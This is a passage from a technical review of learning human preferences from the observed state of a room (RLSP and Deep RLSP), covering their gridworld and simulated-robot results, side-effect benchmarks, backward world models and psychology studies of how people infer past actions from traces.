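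This happened partly because the designers included features for the train's position. Without them, the robot would have had no reason to stop the train. Relative reachability doesn't use features, and it did well here. It didn't penalize the train's movement, since the train would have moved whether or not the robot did anything, but it would have penalized breaking the train, because that is irreversible.

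RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and the train's position no weight. The algorithm is given the dynamics, so it can infer that an intact train would be where it is whatever Alice wanted. This partly answers Krakovna and colleagues, who say in a revised version of their paper that they would expect the method of Shah and colleagues to interfere in changing environments, because it uses the starting state, s_0, as a baseline. But RLSP uses s_0 only as evidence of what Alice was trying to do, and doesn't compare later states with it.

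The answer is partial because a train on a loop keeps returning to the same places, and the sushi gets eaten. Suppose Alice is the hungry customer, and she could have taken the dish at any time in the last ten steps but preferred to wait for it. RLSP assumes that her interest in the dish ended at s_0, when it was still uneaten. It might well infer that she wanted the dish to stay uneaten, which would give the robot a reason to take it away from her.

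### Apples and batteries

In the apple world there are three trees and a basket, and the specified reward is zero everywhere. The basket is empty in the start state and holds two apples in the observed state. RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket, and the robot continued picking apples. It also gave a negative weight to apples on trees and a small positive weight to carrying apples. These last two weights look like by-products, since Alice had to pick each apple from a tree and carry it to the basket.

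Neither penalty could have succeeded here, because when the specified reward is zero and the only other term is a penalty, the robot can't do better than stand still. The result therefore shows that RLSP can get a robot to act without a specified reward, which penalties can't do. Shah and colleagues were not sure that a robot should take up a job on this sort of evidence. It might pick apples when Alice had asked for something else.

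The battery world tests whether a method allows a side effect that Alice would welcome. The toy train can't break, but it stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Two batteries are available in the start state, and one remains in the observed state, with the train still running. The supply isn't replenished, so using a battery is irreversible. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. The robot's instructions include both goals in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

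In the hard version, a robot that followed only the explicit reward went to the door and let the train run down. Both penalties counted picking up the battery as damage. A robot with either penalty succeeded in the easy version only when the penalty was small enough for the explicit reward to outweigh it, and it failed in the hard version. With RLSP, the robot picked up the battery and waited at the purple door, leaving only to put the battery in the train.

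The weights RLSP inferred were partly wrong. They implied that Alice wants the train to run and also that she doesn't want batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. The mistake did no harm in this world, since the only way to get rid of a battery was to put it in the train. In a house with a dustbin, the same weights would reward a robot for throwing the spare batteries away.

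A weakness of the tests is that the robot always acts in the room it learned from, where a wrong weight that happens to fit s_0 seldom matters. A second room with the same objects but different exits would be a harder test of whether the algorithm had learned what Alice wants.

### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last room, the vase is far from the direct route between Alice's starting corner and her goal, but it stands on the robot's route to the purple door. RLSP gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

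Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that all the routes on which Alice could have broken the vase are very long, so they contribute little to the likelihood. Lindner and Shah describe the room as a demonstration of what an algorithm can't learn, and say that a good one should infer little about the vase here. RLSP met that standard, even though the vase was broken.

The two penalties saved it because they don't need any evidence about Alice, so they would have protected a worthless object just as well. When the room contains no evidence either way, something else has to determine the robot's default behavior, and with RLSP alone that is the assigned task.

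### If the robot doesn't know where Alice started

All of these results assume that the robot knows the start state. It usually wouldn't, so Shah and colleagues ran the tests again with a uniform prior, which treats every possible start state as equally likely.

Most of the inferred weights shrank. In the room with the vase, the algorithm now included many pasts in which Alice was never in a position to break anything, so the intact vase was weaker evidence of her preferences. In the apple world, the basket ended with two apples but might have started with one or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer and was presumably less keen on them. The weight against batteries also shrank slightly, because one battery might have been gone from the beginning. The robot still behaved well in all of these worlds.

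The weight on broken trains instead became slightly more negative. Shah and colleagues think this may be because some of the new start states put Alice closer to the track, where she would have had more chances to step on the train.

The carpets also came out better. With all the start states in play, many routes missed them, and their weight fell to nearly zero.

The most surprising change was in the room with the far-away vase, where the robot now walked around it. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest way to the black door would have gone through the vase. The algorithm therefore considered some pasts in which the vase survived because she took care to avoid it. Suppose one start state in ten is like this, and an indifferent Alice would always break the vase when it was in her way. The vase would then survive 90% of the time if she were indifferent, and nearly always if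 she cared about it. An intact vase is therefore only weak evidence that she cared, but even a slightly negative weight on breaking it can change the robot's route if the detour is short.

Shah and colleagues say the improvement came from correcting overfitting, because the algorithm had inferred too much from the few pasts that fitted a known start. That seems right for the carpets, but I think it overrates the algorithm in the case of the far-away vase. The known start was correct, and so was the conclusion that it gave the robot no information about the vase. The robot saved the vase because it had less information about Alice's day, and so partly attributed the vase's survival to care that she had never needed to take.

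### How long Alice has been at it

The robot also has to assume a horizon, T, the number of steps for which Alice had been acting. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed T while keeping the observed state the same. They kept the uniform prior for this, because with a known start, Alice often couldn't have reached the observed state in T steps. If she is ten squares from where she began, for example, she can't have taken only three steps.

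The algorithm performed worse when the assumed horizon was too short. One or two steps could be the start of almost any plan, so its estimate of Alice's preferences remained uncertain.

When the robot assumed that Alice had acted for more steps than she really had, it still learned what not to do, because an intact vase is stronger evidence after more steps. But it became worse at inferring her preference for picking apples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indifferent Alice would put an apple in the basket once every 40 steps. In ten steps she would collect a quarter of an apple on average, so two apples are a clear sign of interest. In a hundred steps she would collect two and a half, so two apples suggest that she has no interest in picking them.

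Performance dropped in the battery world for a stranger reason. The state of the train shows that someone gave it a battery two steps before the robot arrived. If Alice had been there for a hundred steps, she must have waited until the 98th, leaving the train standing still for most of that time with batteries lying next to it. She would have acted sooner if she wanted the train to run, and probably wouldn't have bothered if she didn't care, so no set of weights explains her behavior well.

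Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP degrades gracefully when the assumed horizon, T, is wrong, because at worst the robot does what it would have done with the specified reward alone. However, they chose specified rewards that make the robot do the wrong thing, so the worst case is still a failure. They also say that the result may be specific to their gridworlds. Real people make long plans, and a robot that assumes too short a horizon might see only part of a plan and infer a bad reward from it. Chandra and colleagues call RLSP highly sensitive to T, and Lindner and Shah write that a wrong value could cause bad results, which is one reason they designed Deep RLSP to depend on it less.

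The good results with long horizons are also partly due to the choice of rooms. If Alice took ten steps and the robot assumes she took a hundred, it credits her with ninety extra steps of care. This mistake does no harm in these rooms, because Alice wants to keep all the fragile things in them. If a room had contained a cardboard box that was intact only by luck, and the robot had needed to crush it to finish its errand, too much caution would have lowered the robot's score.

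### What six tasks can establish

RLSP succeeded in five of six tasks, but this is not a useful success rate because Shah and colleagues built each world to bring out one property of the algorithm. They describe the suite as a proof of concept. The tasks do show that RLSP can recover a preference from a single state and can distinguish a train that moves by itself from apples that somebody picked.

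The algorithm started with the exact dynamics and a short list of suitable features, so it only had to infer which of those features Alice cared about and whether she wanted more or less of each.

The tests used no real person's behaviour, and a single, fairly sensible Alice could have produced the observed states. Nothing was in the rooms because she had forgotten it or because her flatmate liked it. Lindner and Shah got the same behaviour when they reran the tests with Deep RLSP, but they used the same rooms and hand-made features. The rerun therefore tested the new algorithm but not how it would perform in messier homes.

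### Benchmarks in which nobody has lived

RLSP could have been tested on side-effect benchmarks that other people had already built. The best known is a box-pushing puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A box blocks the robot's way to its goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A hidden performance score deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

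Shah did not use such tests because no human has acted in them. RLSP relies on Alice having had time to arrange the world, but here a designer placed the box. An algorithm that inferred her intentions from the box's position would probably get them wrong. Shah regards this as a fault in the benchmarks, because they leave out a fact about the real world that a robot could use. The argument is good, but it also means that RLSP was not tried on the tests where it was most likely to do badly.

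Later work on side effects has mostly used simulated worlds in which no one acted before the agent. SafeLife, a larger gridworld, contains patterns of living green cells that the agent should leave alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the scoring compares the green cells at the end of a run with the cells as they would have been if the world had evolved naturally. The patterns matter because the true reward includes them, not because an earlier inhabitant grew them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step, as Krakovna and colleagues had recommended.

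Researchers also still use the box puzzle. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives an agent a description of the grid that never mentions safety. Pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points but is really worth 35, while the detour earns 43 and is worth 43. The agent has to learn from experience that the corner is bad. The study also poses the problem in written office scenarios about migrating a database or handling support tickets. A real database would contain many traces of the people who had used it, but in these scenarios the agent again learns from its own experience of danger.

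*TaskGround* (2026) uses a setting closer to a lived-in home. Its benchmark, FullHome, gives an agent a complete simulated household and a request, and the agent has to work out what the task involves. But the agent already knows from the request what somebody wants, whereas the robot in the apple world had to infer this from the basket alone.

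## Experiments with simulated robot bodies

The exact version of RLSP needs a table with an entry for every possible state, which is impossible to write for a robot whose joints can bend to any angle at any speed. In 2021, Lindner and Shah introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces the table with a few hundred simulated pasts that could plausibly have led to the observed state. They tested it on simulated robot bodies, and in the most striking case it learned from a single state to balance a two-legged robot on one leg. On simpler tasks, it often did worse than a method that ignores the past.

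### Running time backwards

Deep RLSP uses reversed versions of the policy and the dynamics. The inverse policy takes the state Alice has reached and predicts which action she has just taken. The inverse dynamics model takes that state and that action and predicts where she was before. By alternating between the two, the algorithm can work its way back from s_0 one step at a time:

p(past | s_0, θ) = Π_t p(a_t | s_{t+1}, θ) × p(s_t | a_t, s_{t+1}, θ)

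Each factor depends only on the state that came next, because later events carry no further information about how Alice got there.

The gradient takes three steps. The algorithm simulates backwards from s_0 and counts the features along the way. It then starts from the earliest state it reached, simulates forwards with the current policy, and counts the features again. Finally it subtracts:

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) ≈ average features going backwards − average features going forwards

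In the earlier example of the intact vase, with a weight of 0 on "broken", the backward runs contain no broken time steps, because a vase that is intact now was intact at every earlier step. The forward runs contain 2.125 broken time steps on average, so the difference is −2.125, as in the exact calculation. The learner therefore lowers the weight, the policy breaks the vase less often, and the updates stop when the forward runs resemble the backward ones.

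Alice's likely recent actions depend on what she wants, so the policies need retraining as θ changes. Lindner and Shah train the forward policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose objective matches Boltzmann-rational choice. They then train the inverse policy on the forward policy's moves. They train the inverse dynamics model only once, at the start, on recordings of mostly random movement. Updating it later didn't help and sometimes made the results much worse.

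The forward runs use the real simulator. When Lindner and Shah tried to learn the forward dynamics too, the resulting policies worked in the learned model but failed in the actual environment. Deep RLSP therefore still requires someone to supply the rules by which the world changes, though it no longer requires a list of states.

### Learned features, short pasts and a missing start

Deep RLSP also learns its own features. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode each state as a list of numbers from which it can rebuild the state. Here the list has 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The network trains on 100 runs of random movement, without human labels.

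Features learned this way describe how states differ, but not necessarily in the ways people care about. Lindner and Shah didn't expect an autoencoder to single out the purple door from the other squares in the gridworlds, so they used the hand-made features there. Random movement caused another problem for the robot that balances a pole. The pole fell almost at once, so the inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced pole looks like. Lindner and Shah added recordings of an expert policy balancing it, so the learner had already seen the skill it was supposed to infer.

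The horizon starts at one step and grows by one when the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at the latest, until it reaches ten steps. Lindner and Shah found this slow lengthening crucial, since short backward and forward runs are much easier to match than long ones. They tried horizons of up to 30 steps and got worse results. Each backward step builds on the previous guess, so errors compound. The simulated pasts looked reasonable up to about ten steps and went badly wrong after that.

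Ten steps of the simulated running robot last about half a second. The argument about Alice's vase relies mostly on the months in which she could have broken it, and a learner that can look back only half a second can't use evidence from those months.

The exact algorithm also uses whatever the learner knows about the start state, but Deep RLSP can't, because its inverse models learn from trajectories that begin in many different states. Lindner and Shah give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. Someone who knew that she had set out from Tokyo would infer a different flight than someone who knew that she had set out from New York.

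In return, the horizon no longer has to match the time Alice spent acting, a requirement that had caused trouble in the gridworlds. But without a start state, the algorithm could infer that s_-T was the same as s_0 and Alice did nothing. Lindner and Shah mention this danger and say it wasn't a problem in their experiments. Their robots are a favourable case, though, because a robot in mid-leap can't have hung in the air for ten steps, whereas a furnished room could easily have stayed the same for that long or much longer.

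They also tried giving more weight to simulated pasts that began in states similar to a known start state. This made no difference in the gridworlds and no consistent difference for the robots.

### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

The main tests use three bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The inverted pendulum is a cart that has to keep a pole upright, the half-cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and the hopper has a single leg. For each task, Lindner and Shah trained a policy with SAC on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. They then used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from those states alone, trained a new policy on the inferred reward, and scored that policy on the true reward.

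They compared it with three other methods. AverageFeatures skips the simulation and sets the weights to the observed state's features, scaled to a standard length, or to the average of these if there are several states. It treats whatever features the observed state has as good. Waypoints rewards the robot for resembling any one of the observed states. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains one network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the policy to make them hard to distinguish. GAIL had more information because it was given transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state.

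The table gives average scores over three training runs, for 1 / 10 / 50 observed states. With one state, Waypoints is the same as AverageFeatures.

| Task | SAC on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | – / 4 / 4 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | – / −10 / −126 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
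| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | – / −80 / −509 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | – / 58 / 14 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | – / 709 / 1,612 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to make the simulated cheetah run in the right direction, reaching 35% of the SAC score forwards and 43% backwards. That is an achievement for a learner that never saw an action or a reward. On the forward task, GAIL failed to get the cheetah running in the right direction even with 50 transitions.

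The table has two rows for the hopper because the usual scoring was misleading. Deep RLSP's policies hopped but often fell over, which ended the run, while GAIL's policies stood still or toppled slowly and so lasted longer. Lindner and Shah therefore also scored the same policies in a version where a fall reduces the score but does not end the run.

The pendulum is the only body on which Deep RLSP clearly beat AverageFeatures, with an average score of 303 against 6 when given one state. But the standard error of the 303 is 299. With three runs and no negative scores, this can only happen if one run scored about 900 and the other two scored close to zero. The averages for 10 and 50 states have the same pattern, so Deep RLSP learned to balance the pole in three of nine runs, and AverageFeatures in none. This favors Deep RLSP, but the learner also had the expert recordings to help it.

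### When the observed state is enough

AverageFeatures scored higher than Deep RLSP in nine of the twelve comparisons on running and hopping. It reached 93% of the SAC score on backward running when given one state. This surprised Lindner and Shah, who concluded that a single state specifies running behavior very well.

One reason is that a MuJoCo state includes the speed of every joint as well as its position, whereas a photograph of Alice's living room contains no speeds. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that including speeds makes the task easier than it sounds. A state taken from a backward run shows a body moving backwards. AverageFeatures turns that state into a direction, and the robot earns more reward by going further in that direction, which here means running faster. A balanced pole is upright and almost still, so such a reward probably has little to amplify.

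The purpose of the simulation is clearer in the gridworlds, where Deep RLSP behaved like the exact algorithm but AverageFeatures failed in several rooms. In the battery world, where one battery was left, AverageFeatures inferred that the robot should not use batteries up. In the apple world, the robot collected apples, but AverageFeatures also rewarded it for staying where Alice had stood, so it avoided the furthest tree. In the room with the vase, AverageFeatures gave the vase no weight because the feature counted broken vases and the count was zero. Lindner and Shah think it would probably have succeeded if the feature had counted unbroken ones.

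Deep RLSP does better in these rooms because it subtracts what would have happened anyway, such as dust settling, whereas AverageFeatures would reward the dust. The half-cheetah is alone on flat ground, and nearly everything about its state results from its own movements. That leaves very little to subtract, so the locomotion tests don't cover the situation in which simulating the past should help most.

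The experiments also involved no people. A policy trained on the true reward produced every observed state, so each one came from near-optimal behaviour. The 10 or 50 states were independent samples of the same behaviour, whereas a household robot gets one snapshot of a room left by somebody who may have been tired or interrupted. Lindner and Shah also point out that the "human" and the robot had the same body. The robot could therefore copy the inferred policy, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner can't copy the way Alice arranges flowers.

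### Balancing on one leg

For a harder test, Lindner and Shah looked for behaviours that are difficult to describe with a reward. They ran Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills (DADS), an algorithm that learns distinct ways of moving, on the half-cheetah and kept the only two skills that weren't forms of running. In one, the cheetah moves forward in big leaps. In the other, it balances on its front leg and creeps forward.

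From a single state of the cheetah balancing, Deep RLSP learned to balance on one leg and move forward in small jumps. The movement was more erratic than the original behaviour, and the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. Lindner and Shah suspect that the short horizon is the cause, since a policy that matches ten steps can still be unstable over a hundred. Given one transition, GAIL balanced on the front leg and the head together and hardly moved. Given 10 or 50 transitions, its behaviour no longer looked like balancing.

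Jumping was harder to learn than balancing on one leg. Given one state, Deep RLSP produced erratic hops. With 10 states the jumps were slightly bigger, and with 50 they came fairly close to the original. A cheetah flying through the air at speed could be doing many things, including a flip, but very few behaviours would leave it nearly motionless on one leg.

AverageFeatures and Waypoints produced nothing that resembled either skill. This is the best evidence from the robot bodies that simulating the past helps, but it rests on the researchers watching videos and judging for themselves. They also tried to measure similarity by training a small network to distinguish the learned behaviour from the original. The network did this about equally well for all the methods, including those that looked hopeless on video, so the researchers discarded the measure.

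In this test the researchers judged the policy that Deep RLSP had built up while inferring the reward, without training a new one on that reward. When they trained new policies on the inferred reward, the jumping became very erratic and the balancing cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips. The inferred rewards worked under light optimisation but failed under heavy optimisation. This matters for Alice's robot because it has to plan with the inferred reward itself.

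### Agents that have to keep an eye on someone

Deep RLSP's features come from an autoencoder that is not trained to single out what a person cares about. An agent that has to deal with people might develop more useful features. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, tested this idea in a small gridworld with a simulated human.

The agent earns reward by pressing a button that collects apples. If the agent takes too many, the human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can switch on an electric fence that scares the human off, but the fence reduces its reward at every step. The best strategy is to switch it on just before the human loses patience, so a successful agent has to keep track of the human's mood.

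Wichers then used 50 labelled examples to train a small classifier that predicts whether the human is content, based on the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network. He scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a content human above a random case with a discontented one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Agent's internal activity | 0.93 |
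| Most informative single unit in the agent | 0.88 |
| Image of the gridworld | 0.80 |
| Internal activity of an agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder's code for the image | 0.60 |

The fourth row is the important control. An agent with no reason to care about the human's reaction was no more informative than the picture itself, so the advantage didn't come just from having a trained network. The last row is discouraging for Deep RLSP because the autoencoder's code was poor at revealing whether the human was content, even though the autoencoder could rebuild the image well enough for a viewer to count the apples.

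The experiment, however, shows less than the paper's title suggests. The agent learned to predict when the human would retaliate, so it would not have learned a preference that the human never enforced. An agent working beside a person too polite to object would be in the same position as the control agent. The method also needs someone to label the 50 examples, whereas RLSP needs no labels. Wichers proposed using the extracted preferences as a new reward and repeating the process, but left this for later work.

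### Better models of the past

Lindner and Shah wrote that good enough inverse models were quite hard to train, and that this could be a significant barrier to using Deep RLSP in practice. They hoped general progress in machine learning would remove the barrier. Five years later, models can reconstruct the past much better in some cases, but mostly with help that a robot in Alice's living room wouldn't have.

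Most work on IRL still starts from recorded behaviour. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) reduces the amount of data needed, but its method still learns from demonstrated trajectories. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that the person is already good at the task, but their method still learns from observing the person act. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the problem in terms of observed trajectories or a known expert policy.

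Other researchers work from one state or a few, but treat them as targets. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) give a simulated robot arm a single observation of a block in the correct bin. Without rewards or demonstrations, the arm learns to move, then to push the block, and then to pick it up and place it. The researchers chose the goal state for the robot, as with the photograph of the laid table. *PLAT* (2026) controls a humanoid robot with a few timed keyframes, but its training still requires the complete motion between them.

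Models that run backwards have improved more. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, built one on DreamerV3, a widely used system that learns to predict its environment. They reversed the order of the training data and paired each image with the action before it, so that the model predicts the previous state from the current state and that action, as the inverse dynamics model in Deep RLSP does. They used it to show people what an agent's surroundings would have had to look like for the agent to behave as expected. This helped people find the causes of the agent's failures, but only in a small game world to which the researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent.

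*Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (2024) is the closest to Deep RLSP in technique. It uses a reverse dynamics model and a reverse policy to generate paths leading into states an expert visited. It uses these paths to improve imitation of recorded demonstrations, not to infer what the expert wanted. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a model for robot control, uses a backward predictor only during training.

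*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports the longest accurate backward runs. Its model has the form of the equations of classical mechanics, so it can run forward or backward in time. On two simulated pendulums, it recovered earlier angles about as well as it predicted later ones, and was much more accurate than guessing for up to 20 steps. That is twice the horizon of Deep RLSP, though on a much simpler body.

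Yalovetzky and colleagues gave the model the recorded actions to replay in reverse, but a single snapshot doesn't include those actions. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that when a system infers actions afterwards, its errors accumulate at the edges of its training data, where good information is most needed. An unusual arrangement that took effort to make, such as a house of cards, is likely to lie at such an edge.

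The model also doesn't work for systems with heavy friction. This is partly a limit of its design, but friction also erases information about the past, whatever the design. A cup that slid across the table and a cup that someone set down gently can end up at rest in the same place. Most things in a home have come to rest, so even a perfect inverse model would often have to give a wide range of possible pasts.

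Image generators have the same limit. In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 scenes in which someone sat on a chair, touched a surface, moved an object or spilled something. They asked models to reconstruct the scene as it had looked before the person left. With an ordinary photograph and a delay of 30 seconds, the reconstructed objects overlapped with the real ones by only 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding heat and ultraviolet images raised this to 0.57, and having a model first name the likely event raised it to 0.74. With both additions, the overlap was 0.85 after one minute but fell to 0.51 after three, as the warm patches faded.

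Video models often have trouble with reversed time itself. In *Can Video Diffusion Models Predict Past Frames?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a standard model to show a dog walking backwards between two pictures, and it made the dog turn round and walk forwards. Training in both directions fixed this, but their model receives both the first and last pictures, while a learner that sees only s_0 has just the last. *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image* (2025) describes a model that needs only one photograph, because the blur records how things were moving. In tests, the model went back three frames before the exposure, about an eightieth of a second, and was already less accurate there than during the exposure.

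The obstacle that Lindner and Shah named has therefore eased for reconstructing the previous state when the action is known. It has eased much less for long pasts with unknown actions, and none of these newer systems uses its reconstructions to infer a reward. Doing so would also require a model that produces many plausible pasts, because RLSP averages over them, and a model that always produced the same one would make the learner's estimate of what Alice wants far too certain.

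## Experiments on how people read traces left by others

Psychologists have run experiments on how people work out what happened in a place from the traces left there. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) divides the task into three stages: detecting that someone was there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why they did it. RLSP skips the first stage because it assumes that Alice acted for T timesteps. Its calculation is closest to the second stage, event reconstruction.

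### Crumbs on the floor

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), 40 people saw plans of 23 small rooms. Each room was a seven-by-seven grid with goals in three corners, up to three doors and sometimes a few walls. Someone had crossed the room and dropped a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants rated how likely it was that this person had been heading for each goal and had come in through each door.

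The researchers compared the ratings with a model that uses Bayes' rule:

p(door, goal | scene) ∝ p(door, goal) × Σ p(scene | path) × p(path | door, goal), over all paths

Like RLSP's formula, this one sums over histories that nobody saw. The last factor describes how people walk to their goals, and the one before it describes how walking leaves traces. The model assumes that crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along the path, so p(scene | path) is 1 divided by the path's length if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 otherwise.

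Suppose, with invented numbers, that a room has one door. All the direct routes to corner A cross the crumbs and are six squares long. Half of the direct routes to corner C cross them, but those are ten squares long, and no direct route to corner B crosses them. The probability of the crumbs being there is then 1/6 if the person was going to A, 1/20 for C and 0 for B. If the three goals were equally likely initially, the observer should now assign a probability of 77% to A and 23% to C.

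The model's inference problem is easier than RLSP's. It chooses among at most nine combinations of door and goal, while RLSP searches infinitely many combinations of weights. It also needs no horizon, because the walk ends at the goal. Its walker makes far fewer mistakes than Alice does in the vase example. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and at the setting the researchers chose, a step in the wrong direction, which wastes two steps, is about 600,000 times less likely than a step in the right one. The crumbs are informative only because of this assumption, since if people wandered, a pile in one corner could have come from somebody going anywhere.

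The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants also spread their ratings over several goals, a sign of doubt, in the same rooms where the model did. But Lopez-Brau and colleagues had told them that every door was equally likely and that the person went straight to one goal, which the model also assumes. The ratings were also averaged over 40 people, which could make cruder individual guesses look finely graded. The correlation also can't measure whether people were right, because nobody had really walked through these rooms and so there was no true answer.

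People might have used a rule of thumb instead, such as picking the goal nearest to the crumbs. The researchers tested this with a statistical model that predicted the goal ratings from the number of doors and the distances between crumbs, goals and doors. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at only r = 0.49, even though they had trained it on participants' own answers. This is decent evidence against simple distance rules, but the test put such rules at a disadvantage, because the researchers had designed the rooms so that the nearest goal was not always the right one, and the model had only 22 rooms to learn from at a time. In an ordinary kitchen, guessing that someone was going to the nearest cupboard may work quite well.

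Observers often know something about the person whose room they see. In a follow-up with 160 people, each plan also showed which doors the person had used, or which goals they had gone to, on nine earlier visits. The model used those visits to set its prior, and its predictions correlated with participants' ratings at 0.91.

### Drawing the route and counting the visitors

If people answer these questions by reconstructing the walk, they should be able to draw it. Another 40 participants drew routes for the same 23 rooms by clicking from square to square. On average, their routes were about 17,000 times more probable under the model than under a random walk that never turned straight back. This is a weak test, because almost any sensible route would pass it. A stronger test compared the proportions of drawn routes that used each door and reached each goal with the ratings from the first experiment,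 whose participants had not drawn routes. The correlation was 0.89.

Each person drew only one route per room, but together the routes covered the plausible alternatives in roughly the right proportions. Lopez-Brau and colleagues take this as a sign that people sample from a range of possible pasts, as a learner like Deep RLSP must, rather than always choosing the most likely one. But each participant may instead have drawn what seemed the single best route, and they may have disagreed about which one that was. Asking the same people to draw the same room several times would help distinguish these explanations.

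The last experiment tested whether people can tell how many visitors had been in a room. Forty participants saw 15 rooms, each with two piles of crumbs, and judged whether one person or two had left them. This inference again relies on the assumption that people walk efficiently. If no direct route from a door to a goal crosses both piles, two visitors are the better explanation. The model compares how probable the scene is given one route and given two.

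The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91), compared with 0.19 for a rule based on distances. People and the model disagreed most in rooms where the evidence only weakly favored one answer. So people can count visitors when the traces are clear, but the evidence that they do this by reconstructing routes is weaker than the evidence that they infer a lone visitor's goal that way. The model also gave one and two visitors equal prior probability, whereas in a real home the prior would have to depend on who lives there.

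### Traces that take some physics to read

Crumbs are an unusually simple trace because dropping them changes nothing else in the room, whereas moving one block in a pile can bring down the others. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*. (Aalap Shah, the first author, is a psychologist at Yale, not the Rohin Shah of RLSP.) In one task, 60 people judged which action someone had taken to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. In one trial, for example, the person might have lifted a red block with one hand, or a blue and a yellow block with both hands. Lifting the red block was the clever choice because the blocks resting on it then fell into their final places.

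Their model, GenEA, represents a body with two hands and simulates how blocks fall. It uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely each plan is from the effort it takes, measured as the total kinetic energy of the movements. GenEA matched people's judgments closely. A version without gravity did substantially worse, as did simple measures of how far the blocks had moved and ChatGPT 5.0, which newer models have since replaced. GenEA still did best when the researchers measured effort in other ways, such as by the length of the plan. People seem to assume that others save effort, and how a model measures that effort doesn't matter much. These participants had an advantage over Alice's robot, though, because they saw the blocks before the person touched them.

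*Multimodal inference through mental simulation* (Beller, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how people combine sights and sounds to work out what happened. Its model simulates only the more promising explanations, and it predicts both people's answers and their eye movements. Predicting eye movements gives more direct evidence that people simulate possible pasts, because where someone looks gives a clue to what they are considering before they answer.

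People can also infer past actions from social evidence, such as praise. In an experiment in *Inference from social evaluation*, by Davis, Allen and colleagues, participants heard how much a co-worker praised someone for picking up a coffee, and inferred which route that person had taken to the office. A detour takes effort and effort earns praise, so participants could work backwards from the praise to the detour. The paper's models assume sophisticated reasoning, but Davis and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used shortcuts.

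### When there is no trace

The crumbs and the moved blocks, like the apples in Alice's basket, are evidence because someone's action left a visible change, while the vase is evidence because nothing has happened to it. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) tested how children reason about missing traces and found that children consider how difficult it would have been to hide a trace.

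Lopez-Brau and colleagues explain the idea with an upside-down cup. If the cup is full of rice, anyone who lifts it and puts it back will probably leave some grains on the table. If it covers a few large rocks, they can put it back without leaving a trace. So a clean table is good evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but weak evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rocks. RLSP learned almost nothing from the far-away vase for the same reason. The children's task was easier, though, because they had to infer what someone had done, while the robot has to infer what Alice was taking care not to do.

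### Telling a person's work from nature's

In the crumb experiments, participants knew from the start that someone had been in the room. Outside the laboratory, they would have to notice this themselves, which some clever animals apparently can't do. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but according to Lopez-Brau and colleagues, they routinely fail to infer from a python's tracks that a python is in the nearby bush, even after seeing a python make such tracks.

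Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010), in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, found that by 12 months, infants associate agents with creating order and inanimate objects with creating disorder. According to Lopez-Brau's 2023 dissertation, *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, the infants watched a ball turn a messy pile of blocks into two neat columns sorted by colour. They looked longer when the ball had no eyes or other animal features, which psychologists usually interpret as surprise. Ma and Xu (2013) reported that even nine-month-olds attributed a regular sequence of colours to a human hand rather than a mechanical one.

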